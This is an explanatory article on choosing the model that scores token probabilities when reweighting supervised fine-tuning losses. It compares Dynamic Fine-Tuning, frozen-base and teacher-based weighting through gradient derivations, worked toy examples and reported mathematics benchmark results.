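# Choosing the model that scores token surprise when reweighting fine-tuning losses

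## What token surprise is and why the scoring model matters

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, called the demonstration, which a person or another model wrote. Training raises the probability that the model being trained, called the learner, gives to the demonstration. Developers use this method to turn a general text predictor into a model that follows instructions, works through mathematics or answers medical questions, and many then run reinforcement learning on the result.

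Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Standard fine-tuning gives every token in a demonstration equal weight, but a growing group of methods varies the weights, and many of these base each weight on the probability that some model gives the token. It is an open question which model to use. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) uses the current policy, which is the learner at its present step of training. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the frozen base, an unchanged copy of the learner from before fine-tuning. Other methods use a stronger teacher model, or the excess loss, which is the gap between two models' losses on the same token. Most of the evidence comes from preprints on open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the people who tested a method are usually the people who invented it.

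### The loss and its gradient

At each position in a response, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The loss for the demonstration's token at that position is −log p, where p is the token's probability and log is the natural logarithm. Fine-tuning minimises the sum of these losses over the response. The loss is 0 for a token with probability 1, 0.69 for one with probability 0.5, and 3.91 for one with probability 0.02.

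The same quantity, −log p, is the token's surprise. Surprise is always defined relative to a specific model, so the same token may have a surprise of 3.91 under one model and 0.16 under another.

During training, the learner predicts each token from the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different. This is teacher forcing, which *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes as conditioning each position on the ground-truth prefix. The "teacher" is the demonstration, not a teacher model. Because each position depends only on existing text, one forward pass gives the probabilities for every token in the response, and any second model can also score the same response in one pass.

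The logarithm of p equals the demonstrated token's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits. The derivative of the loss with respect to the demonstrated token's logit is therefore p − 1, and the derivative with respect to any other token's logit is that token's probability. Each training step raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. The gradient on the demonstrated token's logit has size 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.98 when p is 0.02. It hardly grows at lower probabilities. When p falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the gradient's size rises only to 0.999, although the surprise rises from 3.9 to 6.9.

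A few tokens can therefore supply most of the training signal. If a learner gives 90 tokens of a response a probability of 0.98 each and the other ten a probability of 0.02 each, those ten supply 84% of the signal. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He et al., 2026) attributes both the effectiveness and the fragility of fine-tuning to this property. It lets a model learn patterns it would rarely have produced, but it also means that training corrects the model most strongly where the demonstration is most open to doubt.

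### Adding a weight

Token reweighting changes the loss to −w log p, where w is zero or more and w = 1 gives back standard fine-tuning. The gradient on the demonstrated logit becomes w(p − 1). A weight can therefore shrink the pull or enlarge it, but as Li and colleagues point out, it cannot turn the pull around. A learner with w = 0 on a wrong token ignores the token and gets no push away from it. (Tokens share the network's parameters, so training on one can still move the probability of another in either direction.)

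Training code treats w as a fixed number during the backward pass, the computation that produces the gradients. Papers mark this with a "stop-gradient" operator. DFT, which uses the weight w = p, would fail without it. The optimiser would then minimise −p log p, which is zero at p = 1 and also approaches zero as p does. For any token with a probability below about 0.37 (one divided by e), gradient descent would push p towards 0. At p = 0.02, the gradient on the logit would flip from −0.020 to +0.057, and each step would make the demonstrated token less likely. In the general form that Li and colleagues give, differentiating the weight adds a term equal to the loss times the gradient of w, and their result about the pull's direction does not cover that term. Weights from a frozen base or a separate teacher do not need a stop-gradient, because they do not depend on the learner's parameters.

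The weight w depends on the scoring model, which supplies the probabilities, and the weighting rule, which turns them into a weight. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, write four methods in a single formula, and none needs a second model. Standard fine-tuning sets w to 1. A version of focal loss, which emphasizes hard examples, sets it to (1 − p) raised to a power. DFT sets it to p. Their TrimSFT applies a bell curve to the gap between the demonstrated token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens, so both very easy and very hard tokens lose weight. A token with p = 0.02 therefore gets a weight of 1 under standard fine-tuning, 0.98 under focal loss with a power of one, 0.02 under DFT, and nearly 0 under TrimSFT if one other token dominates.

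They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 20,000 problems under each rule. Mean accuracy over five benchmarks was 15.5% with standard fine-tuning, 3.3% with focal loss, 29.3% with DFT and 31.8% with TrimSFT. Every method that used a scoring model used the current policy, so the differences in accuracy came from the rule alone.

Choosing a frozen scorer also leaves open whether improbable tokens should get low or high weight. The probability-based version of PriFT gives a token with probability 0.02 under the frozen base a weight of 0.02. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) also scores tokens with a frozen reference model, but one of its methods keeps nearly full weight on improbable tokens, on the view that they carry the "payload" of the lesson. It gives a token with probability 0.02 a weight of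 at least 0.98.

Testing the effect of the scoring model requires holding the rule fixed, because a comparison that changes both can't show which one caused the difference. Wang and colleagues ran such a test on medical question answering. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 examples, using rules that kept half of the tokens based on their probability or entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens). Replacing the current policy with the frozen base model as the scorer raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points, depending on the rule. With the current policy as the scorer, accuracy ranged from 24.3% to 33.8% across rules. In this experiment, the rule mattered more than the scorer.

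### Three readings of a surprising token

A low p has at least three possible causes, and they call for different treatment.

A token may be surprising because the demonstration is wrong. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, print a worked solution from NuminaMath-CoT, a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems that many papers on token weighting use for training. The problem states that two dates are Mondays, one of them the 250th day of a year, and asks for the weekday of the 150th day of the year before. The solution takes the distance as 100 days and counts back three weekdays to Friday. But 100 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the true distance is a full year longer anyway. The problem also has no answer, because no arrangement of leap years makes both stated dates Mondays. A learner would be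 right to give the "3" a low probability. Under teacher forcing, however, the wrong "3" becomes part of the prefix, and "Friday" follows correctly from it, so surprise can at best show where an error enters and will tend to miss the errors that follow from it.

The token may also have a low probability because it is one of several acceptable wordings. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "essentially", where "basically" or "roughly" would work as well. Many good options split the probability between them, so a low probability for one doesn't indicate a mistake. The paper contrasts this with a position where the answer must be 5 or 6 and only one is correct.

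A token can also have high surprise because the learner lacks the knowledge to predict it. Its training data may never have included a drug's name in the relevant context, or a particular step in a proof. Fine-tuning is meant to supply such knowledge.

Li and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both use a coarser division, between unreliable labels and useful new information. Separating errors from alternative wordings seems worthwhile because mishandling them has different consequences. If training gives less weight to an alternative wording, the learner loses little, since it can already make the point in its own words. Reinforcing an error does harm, and if training gives less weight to knowledge the learner lacks, the learner doesn't acquire it.

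Xie and colleagues provide some evidence of how often these cases occur. In three training responses totalling 1,862 tokens, they mark 178 tokens as improbable for both learner and teacher, and 37 as improbable for the learner but probable for the teacher. The larger group tends to consist of list numbers and connecting words such as "First", "Thus" and "Therefore", and the smaller group of structural tokens tied to the answer. About five in six of the tokens that were improbable for the learner were also improbable for the teacher, and most of those look like matters of style. But three printed examples are limited evidence, and the counts depend on the threshold for "improbable".

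Yu and colleagues inserted noise into demonstrations and measured how much of it fell in the tenth of tokens that each indicator ranked as most important. That tenth contained 40% of the noise for an indicator based on the demonstrated token's probability, 55% for one based on entropy, and 26% for their own combination of the two. A random tenth would contain 10%. Noise was therefore overrepresented in the probability-based tenth, but it still made up only about 3% of the tokens there.

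### One probability, three cases

In an invented example, the learner assigns a probability of 0.02 to each of three tokens, one for each reading: a slip, an alternative wording and a piece of missing knowledge. A teacher assigns them 0.001, 0.05 and 0.85. The example uses the simplest rule, in which a token's weight equals the probability the scoring model assigns to it.

| Token | Learner's probability | Teacher's probability | Pull without weights | Pull with learner's weights | Pull with teacher's weights |
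|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Alternative wording | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| Missing knowledge | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.833 |

If the learner assigns probability 0.02 to each of three demonstration tokens (a slip, a fact it doesn't know, and one of many acceptable wordings), standard fine-tuning pushes it strongly toward all three. Weighting each token's loss by the learner's own probability makes all three updates fifty times smaller, so it suppresses the missing knowledge as much as the slip. Any other function of that probability would also give the three tokens equal weight, because its input is the same for each. Entropy can help with part of the problem, since the learner's distribution is flat where many wordings would do. But when the learner confidently prefers some other token, its distribution can look the same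 whether the demonstration or the learner is wrong.

The teacher's weights do separate the three cases. Missing knowledge gets 17 times the weight of the alternative wording and 850 times the weight of the slip. This separation depends on the teacher being right. If the teacher shares the misconception behind the slip and gives it a weight of 0.85, training reinforces the error more than forty times as strongly as it would with the learner's own weights. If the teacher lacks a true fact and gives it a weight of 0.001, that fact has almost no effect on training.

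### Where the disagreements lie

At the first training step, the current policy and the frozen base are the same model. Wang and colleagues' "online" model starts as a copy of the "pretrained" one, their term for the checkpoint before this fine-tuning, whatever training it had before. Both give the token a probability of 0.02, so under any one weighting rule they produce identical weights and an identical first update.

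The disagreement is about what happens during training. If the learner's probability for the token has risen to 0.30 after several hundred steps, weighting by the current policy gives the token fifteen times the weight that the frozen base gives it. The increase could be seen as real progress that training should build on, or as a product of the training itself that provides no new information about the token. According to the theoretical analysis in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026), weights that change with the learner progressively sharpen its distribution, while static weights steer it towards a fixed distribution determined jointly by the data and the frozen model.

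The teacher's and learner's predictions differ from the first training step, when the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.85 and the learner gives it 0.02. This gap reflects a difference in knowledge, but the teacher need not be a bigger model. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* scores tokens with a frozen copy of the learner that also receives the verified outcome of the problem, so the scorer has the learner's original parameters and better information.

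### Two measures of success

The effects of training often show up as a difference between two scores, Avg@16 and Pass@16, both computed from 16 sampled answers to each benchmark problem. Avg@16 is the mean accuracy over all the samples, and Pass@16 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model that solves each problem in four of its 16 attempts has an Avg@16 of 25% and a Pass@16 of 100%.

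Ordinary fine-tuning can raise Avg@16 while lowering Pass@16. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples without weighting, Avg@16 rose from 21.0% to 23.5% and Pass@16 fell from 64.1% to 55.5%. The model was slightly more likely to be right on a given attempt, but it solved fewer of the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

The number of answers sampled per problem matters when comparing papers. Jia and colleagues draw eight. Using fewer samples makes mean accuracy noisier without changing its expected value, but the share of problems solved at least once can only grow with more attempts. The usual five-benchmark average also counts each benchmark equally, even though AIME24 has just 30 problems, so gaining or losing one of them moves the average Pass@16 by two thirds of a point.

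## What each scoring model drives the learner towards

Whichever model supplies the weights, training pushes the learner towards some distribution over next tokens, which we can calculate for a single context with a little algebra. Suppose many demonstrations share a context (the same prompt and the same response so far) but continue with different tokens. Call the distribution of those continuations q and the learner's distribution p. If 70% of the demonstrations continue with token A and 30% with token B, then q = (0.7, 0.3). The results below are direct calculations from the loss, not published findings, unless a sentence names a paper.

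Without weights, the average loss at this context is −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over the tokens v. It is lowest when p = q. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) states more generally that standard fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions, from the demonstrations to the learner. With enough training, an unweighted learner therefore copies habits in the demonstrations at the rate they occur. If B is a slip in 30% of the demonstrations, the learner will make it 30% of the time.

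### Fixed weights multiply the data by the scorer

Weights from a frozen base or a separate teacher stay the same throughout training. Let w(v) be the weight on a demonstration whose next token is v. The average loss becomes −Σ q(v) w(v) log p(v), which is the unweighted loss with q(v)w(v) in place of q(v). These products don't sum to one, so they need dividing by their total, Z = Σ q(v) w(v). The loss is then lowest at

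p(v) = q(v) w(v) / Z.

The gradient agrees. Its component on the logit of token v is Z p(v) − q(v) w(v), which vanishes at exactly this point.

When the weights are the frozen base's own probabilities, as in the probability version of PriFT, the endpoint is proportional to q times the base distribution. If the base gives A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.8, with the remaining 0.1 spread over tokens that no demonstration uses, the products are 0.07 and 0.24, which normalise to about (0.23, 0.77). The trained learner then favours B by more than three to one, even though the demonstrations favoured A by more than two to one.

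This is the right answer if A is a common slip, because the base's strong preference for B corrects the error in the data. But if A is the correct usage in a specialised field that the base saw little of, the weights make the learner follow the base over 70% of the demonstrations, even though the base is the model that the developers were trying to teach. Multiplying the two distributions is Bayes' rule with the base as the prior and the data as the evidence. The same endpoint is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with log q(v) as the reward and a penalty, with a coefficient of 1, on the KL divergence from the learner to the base.

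The weighting rule determines how much the prior affects the result. In the example, weighting by the square root of the base's probability gives about (0.45, 0.55), while a constant weight gives (0.7, 0.3). A hard cut-off that keeps only tokens with a base probability of at least 0.2 has a stronger effect, since it removes A and the learner ends at (0, 1).

Even with a perfectly calibrated scorer, probability weighting shifts the learner away from the demonstrations. If the base already matches their (0.7, 0.3) distribution, unweighted training changes nothing at this context. Probability weighting still moves the learner to about (0.84, 0.16), because it counts the preference for the first token twice.

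### Teacher weights and teacher matching

The same formula applies when a teacher is the scoring model. With teacher probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), the products are 0.63 and 0.03, which normalize to an endpoint of about (0.95, 0.05). This is more extreme than either the data or the teacher because both prefer A and their odds multiply.

If the teacher also generated the demonstrations by sampling from its own distribution, then q is the teacher distribution and the endpoint is that distribution squared and renormalised. A teacher at (0.9, 0.1) produces a learner at about (0.99, 0.01). Sampling from a model at temperature 0.5 changes its distribution in the same way, making likely tokens likelier. A developer who wants the learner to copy the teacher's distribution should train on this data without the weights, because the data already reflects the teacher's probabilities.

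Teacher weighting differs from knowledge distillation, which trains the learner to match the teacher's whole distribution. Wang and colleagues separate the two by splitting the distillation loss into a term for the demonstrated token and a term for every other token. The first term is the teacher-weighted loss. The second has no counterpart in token weighting, and its absence can reverse the direction of an update. For example, suppose the learner gives tokens A and B probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the teacher gives them (0.9, 0.1), and the demonstration continues with B. Distillation raises the logit of A by an amount proportional to 0.4 and lowers that of B equally, because the teacher gives A a higher probability than the learner does. Teacher weighting instead raises the logit of B, by an amount proportional to 0.05, because the teacher's low probability for B shrinks the update without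 turning it towards A.

### Moving weights favour the most frequent token

Dynamic Fine-Tuning has no fixed w to put into the formula. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the method through an importance-sampling comparison with reinforcement learning, but its endpoint also follows from basic calculus. The gradient of −log p for a demonstrated token is −1/p times the gradient of p. Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies the loss by a weight of p, which the backward pass treats as a constant. This cancels the 1/p and leaves the gradient of −p.

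DFT therefore makes the same updates as a method that maximises the demonstrated token's probability instead of its logarithm. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls DFT "essentially equivalent" to its −p objective, which belongs to a family of losses of the form (1 − p^α)/α. As α approaches zero the loss becomes −log p, and at α = 1 it is 1 − p, which the paper describes as maximising expected prediction accuracy. Multiplying the ordinary loss by p^α, and treating that weight as a constant in the backward pass, gives the same gradient as the family's loss for any α.

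The equivalence holds only for gradients. Li, He and colleagues point out that a loss with coefficients held constant yields the right gradient but need not equal the objective being optimised. A developer who plots p times −log p during a DFT run may therefore see it rise while training works as intended. For example, when a token's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.37, the plotted value rises from 0.08 to 0.37.

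Averaged over the demonstrations, DFT maximises Σ q(v) p(v). In the example this is 0.7 p(A) + 0.3 p(B), which increases whenever probability moves from B to A. The optimum therefore puts all the probability on A, the most frequent demonstrated token. A learner that always picks A would match a new demonstration 70% of the time, compared with 58% for one that copies the data's frequencies.

That gain can reduce coverage. For example, a set of problems may look alike to the learner, although choosing A leads to the right answer in 70% of them and choosing B does in the rest. A learner that always picks A has a mean accuracy of 70% and never solves the other 30% of the problems, however many answers it samples. One that picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has a mean accuracy of 58%, but it solves almost all of the problems at least once in 16 samples.

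The fixed-weight formula also shows how the collapse happens. Suppose we trained to the endpoint with weights from the frozen base, then took new weights from the resulting learner and repeated. Each round multiplies the previous distribution by q, so after n rounds the learner is proportional to the base times q to the power n. With the base probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, A's share after each of the first five rounds is 0.23, 0.40, 0.61, 0.79 and 0.90. The frozen-base method stops after the first round. DFT updates its weights at every step, so it never completes a round, but it approaches the same limit.

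Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe the same movement at the level of whole responses. They write DFT as training on the demonstrations reweighted by the current policy, and argue that a feedback loop concentrates it on responses to which the policy already assigns high probability. To counter this, they add a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the frozen base to the learner, with λ = 0.05. In the example context, that penalty moves DFT's optimum from (1, 0) to about (0.89, 0.10), with the remaining 0.01 on other tokens.

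A frozen base has a very different effect as a penalty than as a weight. Adding the same penalty to unweighted fine-tuning leads the learner to an average of the data and base distributions, in a ratio of 1 to 0.05. The learner ends at about (0.67, 0.32), close to the data. With the base as the weight, it ended at (0.23, 0.77).

### How fast each method learns an improbable token

Training often stops before the learner reaches these endpoints. Wang et al. and Zhu et al., for example, both ran their mathematics training for one pass over the data. In such cases, the size of the gradient on the demonstrated token's logit is a better guide to what the learner picks up than the endpoint is. For a token that starts with a probability of 0.01, the three methods compare as follows.

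| Learner's current probability | Plain loss: 1 − p | Current-policy weight: p(1 − p) | Frozen-base weight: 0.01(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Both weighted methods begin with a pull a hundred times smaller than that of the plain loss. As the learner's probability for the token rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the current-policy pull grows 25-fold, while the frozen-base pull halves. The frozen weight is still based on the token's probability before training.

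The current-policy pull is largest at p = 0.5. For a weight of p^α, the peak is at α/(1 + α), so α = 10, which Li, Qiu and colleagues also tested, puts it at 0.91. They prove more generally that a loss that is a concave function of p has its strongest pull above 0.5, and a convex one below. The standard fine-tuning loss, −log p, is convex, so it pulls hardest on improbable tokens.

In a simple model with two tokens, one repeated demonstration and small steps of constant size, these pulls change how long training takes. Raising the demonstrated token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as long with current-policy weights as with the plain loss, and 100 times as long with frozen-base weights. With current-policy weights, nearly half of that time is spent getting from 0.01 to 0.02. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes only 1.3 times as long as the plain loss with current-policy weights,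 but still 100 times as long with frozen-base weights.

For a token that the base model found very improbable, the frozen weight is more conservative. It keeps suppressing the token even when repetition has begun to make it familiar, while the current-policy weight speeds up its adoption. The continued suppression is useful if the token is an error, but a drawback if it carries knowledge the learner lacked.

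The ratios apply to plain gradient descent, but Wu et al., Zhu et al. and Wang et al. all train with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Making every token's loss weight a hundred times smaller would therefore change little. The model learns a token more slowly when that token's weight is small relative to the weights of other tokens in the same batches.

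How much this matters depends on how improbable the training data is. Li, Qiu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the tokens of its mathematics training set a mean probability of 0.81 before fine-tuning. The mean is about 0.50 for medical reasoning data and about 0.01 for a set of puzzles made from text-art lettering. Weighting each token's loss by its probability p keeps most of the training signal in the mathematics data. In the puzzles it removes nearly all of the signal at the start, leaving the learner few high-weight tokens to build on.

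### Weighting as a mixture target

Xie and colleagues analyse a single update instead of the endpoint. Training towards any target distribution Q with the ordinary cross-entropy loss gives a logit gradient of p − Q. So if any loss produces a logit gradient g at a token position, its update is the same as a cross-entropy update towards Q = p − g. This lets them compare losses that look unrelated.

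For a weighted loss, the gradient is w(p − δ), where δ is the distribution that puts all its probability on the demonstrated token. Substituting it gives

Q = w δ + (1 − w) p.

Xie and colleagues prove that multiplying the loss by a weight w gives the same gradient as training the learner towards a mixture of two distributions, provided w is between 0 and 1 and is held constant in the backward pass. A share w of the mixture comes from the demonstration, and the rest comes from the learner's own current distribution. The second share contributes no gradient because the learner already matches it.

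When the learner gives a demonstrated token a probability of 0.02, standard fine-tuning sets a target of 1 for it. A teacher weight of 0.85 sets a target of 0.853, and a current-policy weight of 0.02 sets a target of 0.0396, just under double the current probability. Xie and colleagues give the general target for probability weighting as 2p − p², where p is the learner's current probability. Once the token reaches 0.30, current-policy weighting sets a target of 0.51, while a frozen-base weight of 0.02 sets a target of 0.314.

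The target moves after each update, so the mixture doesn't describe the finished model. Suppose a learner initially gives the token a probability of 0.02 and reaches each target exactly before receiving the next. Six updates with current-policy weights would raise that probability to 0.73, while six with a weight frozen at 0.02 would raise it to 0.13. If every demonstration in that context used the same token, both methods would keep raising its probability towards 1.

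When the demonstrations vary, averaging their targets gives q(v)w(v) + (1 − Z)p(v). Training settles when this average equals p(v). For fixed weights, this happens at p(v) = q(v)w(v)/Z, which matches the earlier minimiser. If the weights change during training, the average keeps shifting towards the most frequent token.

The mixture reading applies only when w is at most 1. Raw probabilities never exceed 1, whichever model supplies them, but if a developer rescales the weights to average 1, some will be larger. With w = 2 and p = 0.3, the formula gives the demonstrated token a target of 1.7, which isn't a probability. The weighted loss still works, and it pulls the learner towards the demonstrated token more strongly than standard fine-tuning does.

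Xie and colleagues argue from their result that a small weight gives no guidance about which alternative to the demonstration would be better, because it replaces part of the demonstration target with the learner's existing predictions. Their method, Target-SFT, takes some of that replacement from a teacher.

### Where shared parameters change the picture

The analysis so far treats one context as if it had its own adjustable logits, but in a real network all contexts share the same parameters. In long responses, most exact contexts occur only once in the training data. At such a context, q puts all its probability on one token, and any positive weight leads to the same optimum, a probability of 1 for that token. If contexts were separate, the choice of scorer would therefore affect only the speed of learning there.

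The choice of scoring model affects more than learning speed because a network treats many different contexts alike. Suppose it treats two contexts as identical and starts with probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B in both. The first context makes up 60% of the cases and always continues with A, while the second makes up the other 40% and always continues with B. Together they act as one context with q = (0.6, 0.4). Unweighted training gives B a probability of 0.4. Frozen-base weights give it about 0.07, and current-policy weights drive it to zero, even though every demonstration in the second context used B.

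Real networks lie somewhere between separating contexts completely and confusing them completely, and training can teach them to tell contexts apart. But the toy case can explain why some token probabilities fall under DFT, which isolated contexts can't. In an isolated context with a single demonstrated token, a non-negative weight never pushes that token's logit down. Yet Wu and colleagues found that DFT lowered the probabilities of some training tokens while raising others, and Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities of the initially least likely tokens in held-out responses fell towards zero under DFT. Updates made elsewhere in the data must have caused those falls.

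## Scoring with the model being trained

The argument for taking token weights from the model being trained starts with reinforcement learning, which often generalises better than fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes a response y to a prompt x with probability π(y|x) and receives a reward r. A policy-gradient update averages r ∇log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. Wu and colleagues rewrote standard fine-tuning in this form, found a factor in the reward that they considered a fault, and proposed DFT to remove it.

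### Rewriting fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Let y* be the demonstration. Fine-tuning moves the parameters along ∇log π(y*|x). This equals a sum over all possible responses in which an indicator, 1[y = y*], is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else:

Σ 1[y = y*] ∇log π(y|x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y|x) leaves the total unchanged but turns the sum into an average over responses sampled from the policy:

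average over y ∼ π of (1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x).

The fraction now takes the place of the reward, so fine-tuning is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which only an exact copy of the demonstration gets a reward, and that reward is inversely proportional to the policy's probability of writing the copy. A demonstration that the policy would write half the time gets a reward of 2, and one that it would write one time in fifty gets a reward of 50. DFT multiplies the loss by π(y*|x), which cancels the denominator and leaves a reward of 1 for every demonstration.

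Only the current policy's probability, π, cancels the 1/π factor throughout training. If another model supplies the weight s, the reward becomes s/π. For example, the reward is about 0.07 if the frozen base model gives a token probability 0.02 and the current policy gives it 0.30, but 42.5 if a teacher gives it 0.85 and the current policy gives it 0.02.

The derivation averages over the current policy's samples, but the same steps work for samples from the frozen base. The factor is then one over the base's probability, and a weight from the base cancels it. On average, the resulting update is the one we would get by sampling responses from the base, keeping those that match the demonstration and fine-tuning on them without weights. So the derivation favours the current policy only if we want on-policy updates, which reflect what the model would write now. Wu and colleagues also suggest that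 DFT works because low confidence helps to identify noisy demonstrations. That explanation doesn't need the current policy, and they trace it to an imitation-learning method that took its confidence scores from a fixed, previously trained policy.

The DFT paper argues that the 1/π factor destabilizes training by producing excessively large gradients on improbable demonstrations. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the gradient on a demonstrated token's logit never exceeds 1. The gradient of π contains a factor of π that cancels the 1/π. Rewards of 50 would make training erratic if the policy had to produce the demonstration by chance, but fine-tuning reads the demonstration directly. The better argument for DFT concerns how much weight training gives each token relative to the others.

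### How far the update is on-policy

A response of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of about seven in ten billion, so π(y*|x) is unusable as a weight. DFT therefore applies the rule to each token separately, as PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, does with its own importance weights. This changes the method considerably, because a whole-response weight is the same for every token in the response, while per-token weights give surprising tokens less weight than the others.

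With per-token weights, DFT maximises the expected number of tokens that match the demonstration when the model samples one token at each position, given the demonstration's earlier tokens. The update is exactly on-policy for this task but not for writing a whole response, because the model then continues from its own earlier tokens, and DFT never trains on those contexts. A correct response in different words also gets no reward.

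Wu and colleagues compared the versions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Mean accuracy was 15.9% for the base model before training, 15.8% with whole-response weights, 17.2% with a geometric mean of the token probabilities, and 31.6% with per-token weights. Whole-response weights follow most directly from the derivation and had almost no effect, but they are so small that this is a poor test of the principle.

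Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Token Rollout*, turned the guessing task into an algorithm. At each position in a demonstration, they sample 256 tokens from the current policy and give a reward of 1 to those that match the demonstrated token and a lower reward, β, to the rest. With β = 0, the demonstrated token's weight is the share of samples that match it, which approximates its probability, so the method approximates DFT. They trained on 5,000 worked solutions and tested on seven mathematics benchmarks. The β = 0 version averaged 35.3% with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 34.5% for standard fine-tuning, and 45.6% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 37.0%.

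Ming and colleagues credit on-policy data for these gains, but the sampled tokens never become part of the context. At β = 0 the sampling isn't even necessary, since an ordinary forward pass already gives the probability that it estimates. They also call the penalty for wrong guesses crucial. Setting β to −0.1 changed the two averages only to 35.8% and 45.6%, though it added a point on general reasoning with Qwen3-4B. Small differences are what we should expect. Adding the same reward to every sample from a policy leaves the expected update unchanged, so a β of −0.1 mostly multiplies DFT's update by 1.1. (The match isn't exact, because they sample at a temperature of 1.3.)

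An experiment by Wu and colleagues gives some idea of how much the missing contexts matter. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept about 140,000 correct ones for training. Unweighted fine-tuning reached 24.0% on these answers, compared with 18.0% on ordinary demonstrations. DFT reached 35.4%, compared with 31.6%. Training on the model's own text therefore helped both with and without DFT's weights, which suggests that the weights don't replace such text. However, the self-written set was also larger and had passed a correctness check, which may explain some of the gain.

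The policy-gradient view doesn't determine whether the weight should rise or fall with the model's probability. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same view as DFT but arrives at the opposite rule. It treats every demonstration as having a reward of 1 and subtracts the model's current success probability as a baseline. A demonstration with a success probability of 0.02 then gets a weight of 0.98, where DFT's rule would give it 0.02. In reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update, because the baseline also applies to failed samples. Fine-tuning has no failed samples, so the baseline becomes a new weighting rule and needs its own justification.

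### DFT's results

Scoring with the current policy has practical advantages whether or not the derivation holds. Training already computes the policy's probabilities, so DFT takes one changed line of code and no second model. The weights also change as the model learns. If a token was improbable only because the model hadn't yet learned the training set's notation, it regains its influence once the model does.

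In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT. The table gives Avg@16 over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Base | Standard fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

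DFT beat standard fine-tuning on every model, most clearly on the two Qwen models, which already had strong mathematical training. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on some hard benchmarks where DFT did not. For example, standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on OlympiadBench from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. DFT also learned faster, passing the best final accuracy of standard fine-tuning within 10 to 20 steps on that model.

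DFT led at all four learning rates tested, from 0.00001 to 0.0002, so a badly chosen rate doesn't seem to explain the gap. Data quality may explain part of it. On OpenR1-Math, a set of filtered solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 29.2% with standard fine-tuning and 38.2% with DFT. DFT's lead was 9 points instead of 13.6, though the model also made three passes over this data.

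The gains extended to code and images. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 10,000 general responses raised its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 62.2% to 67.7% with DFT, but lowered it to 54.9% with standard fine-tuning. On MathVerse, which tests mathematics with diagrams, a 3-billion-parameter vision model reached 37.5% with DFT and 35.7% without weights. DFT did worse on factual recall. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, standard fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DFT reinforcing the model's existing predictions, and recommend standard fine-tuning for teaching new facts.

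Other groups have reproduced the math gains on Qwen models. With 100,000 examples and Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues measured 26.0% for DFT and 19.2% for standard fine-tuning. But when they trained LLaMA-2-7B on code, DFT scored 19.8%, below standard fine-tuning (26.4%) and the base model (20.3%). DFT seems to need a base model that is already competent at the task.

### Changing the rule while keeping the scorer

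Several later methods keep the current policy as the scoring model and change how its probabilities become weights.

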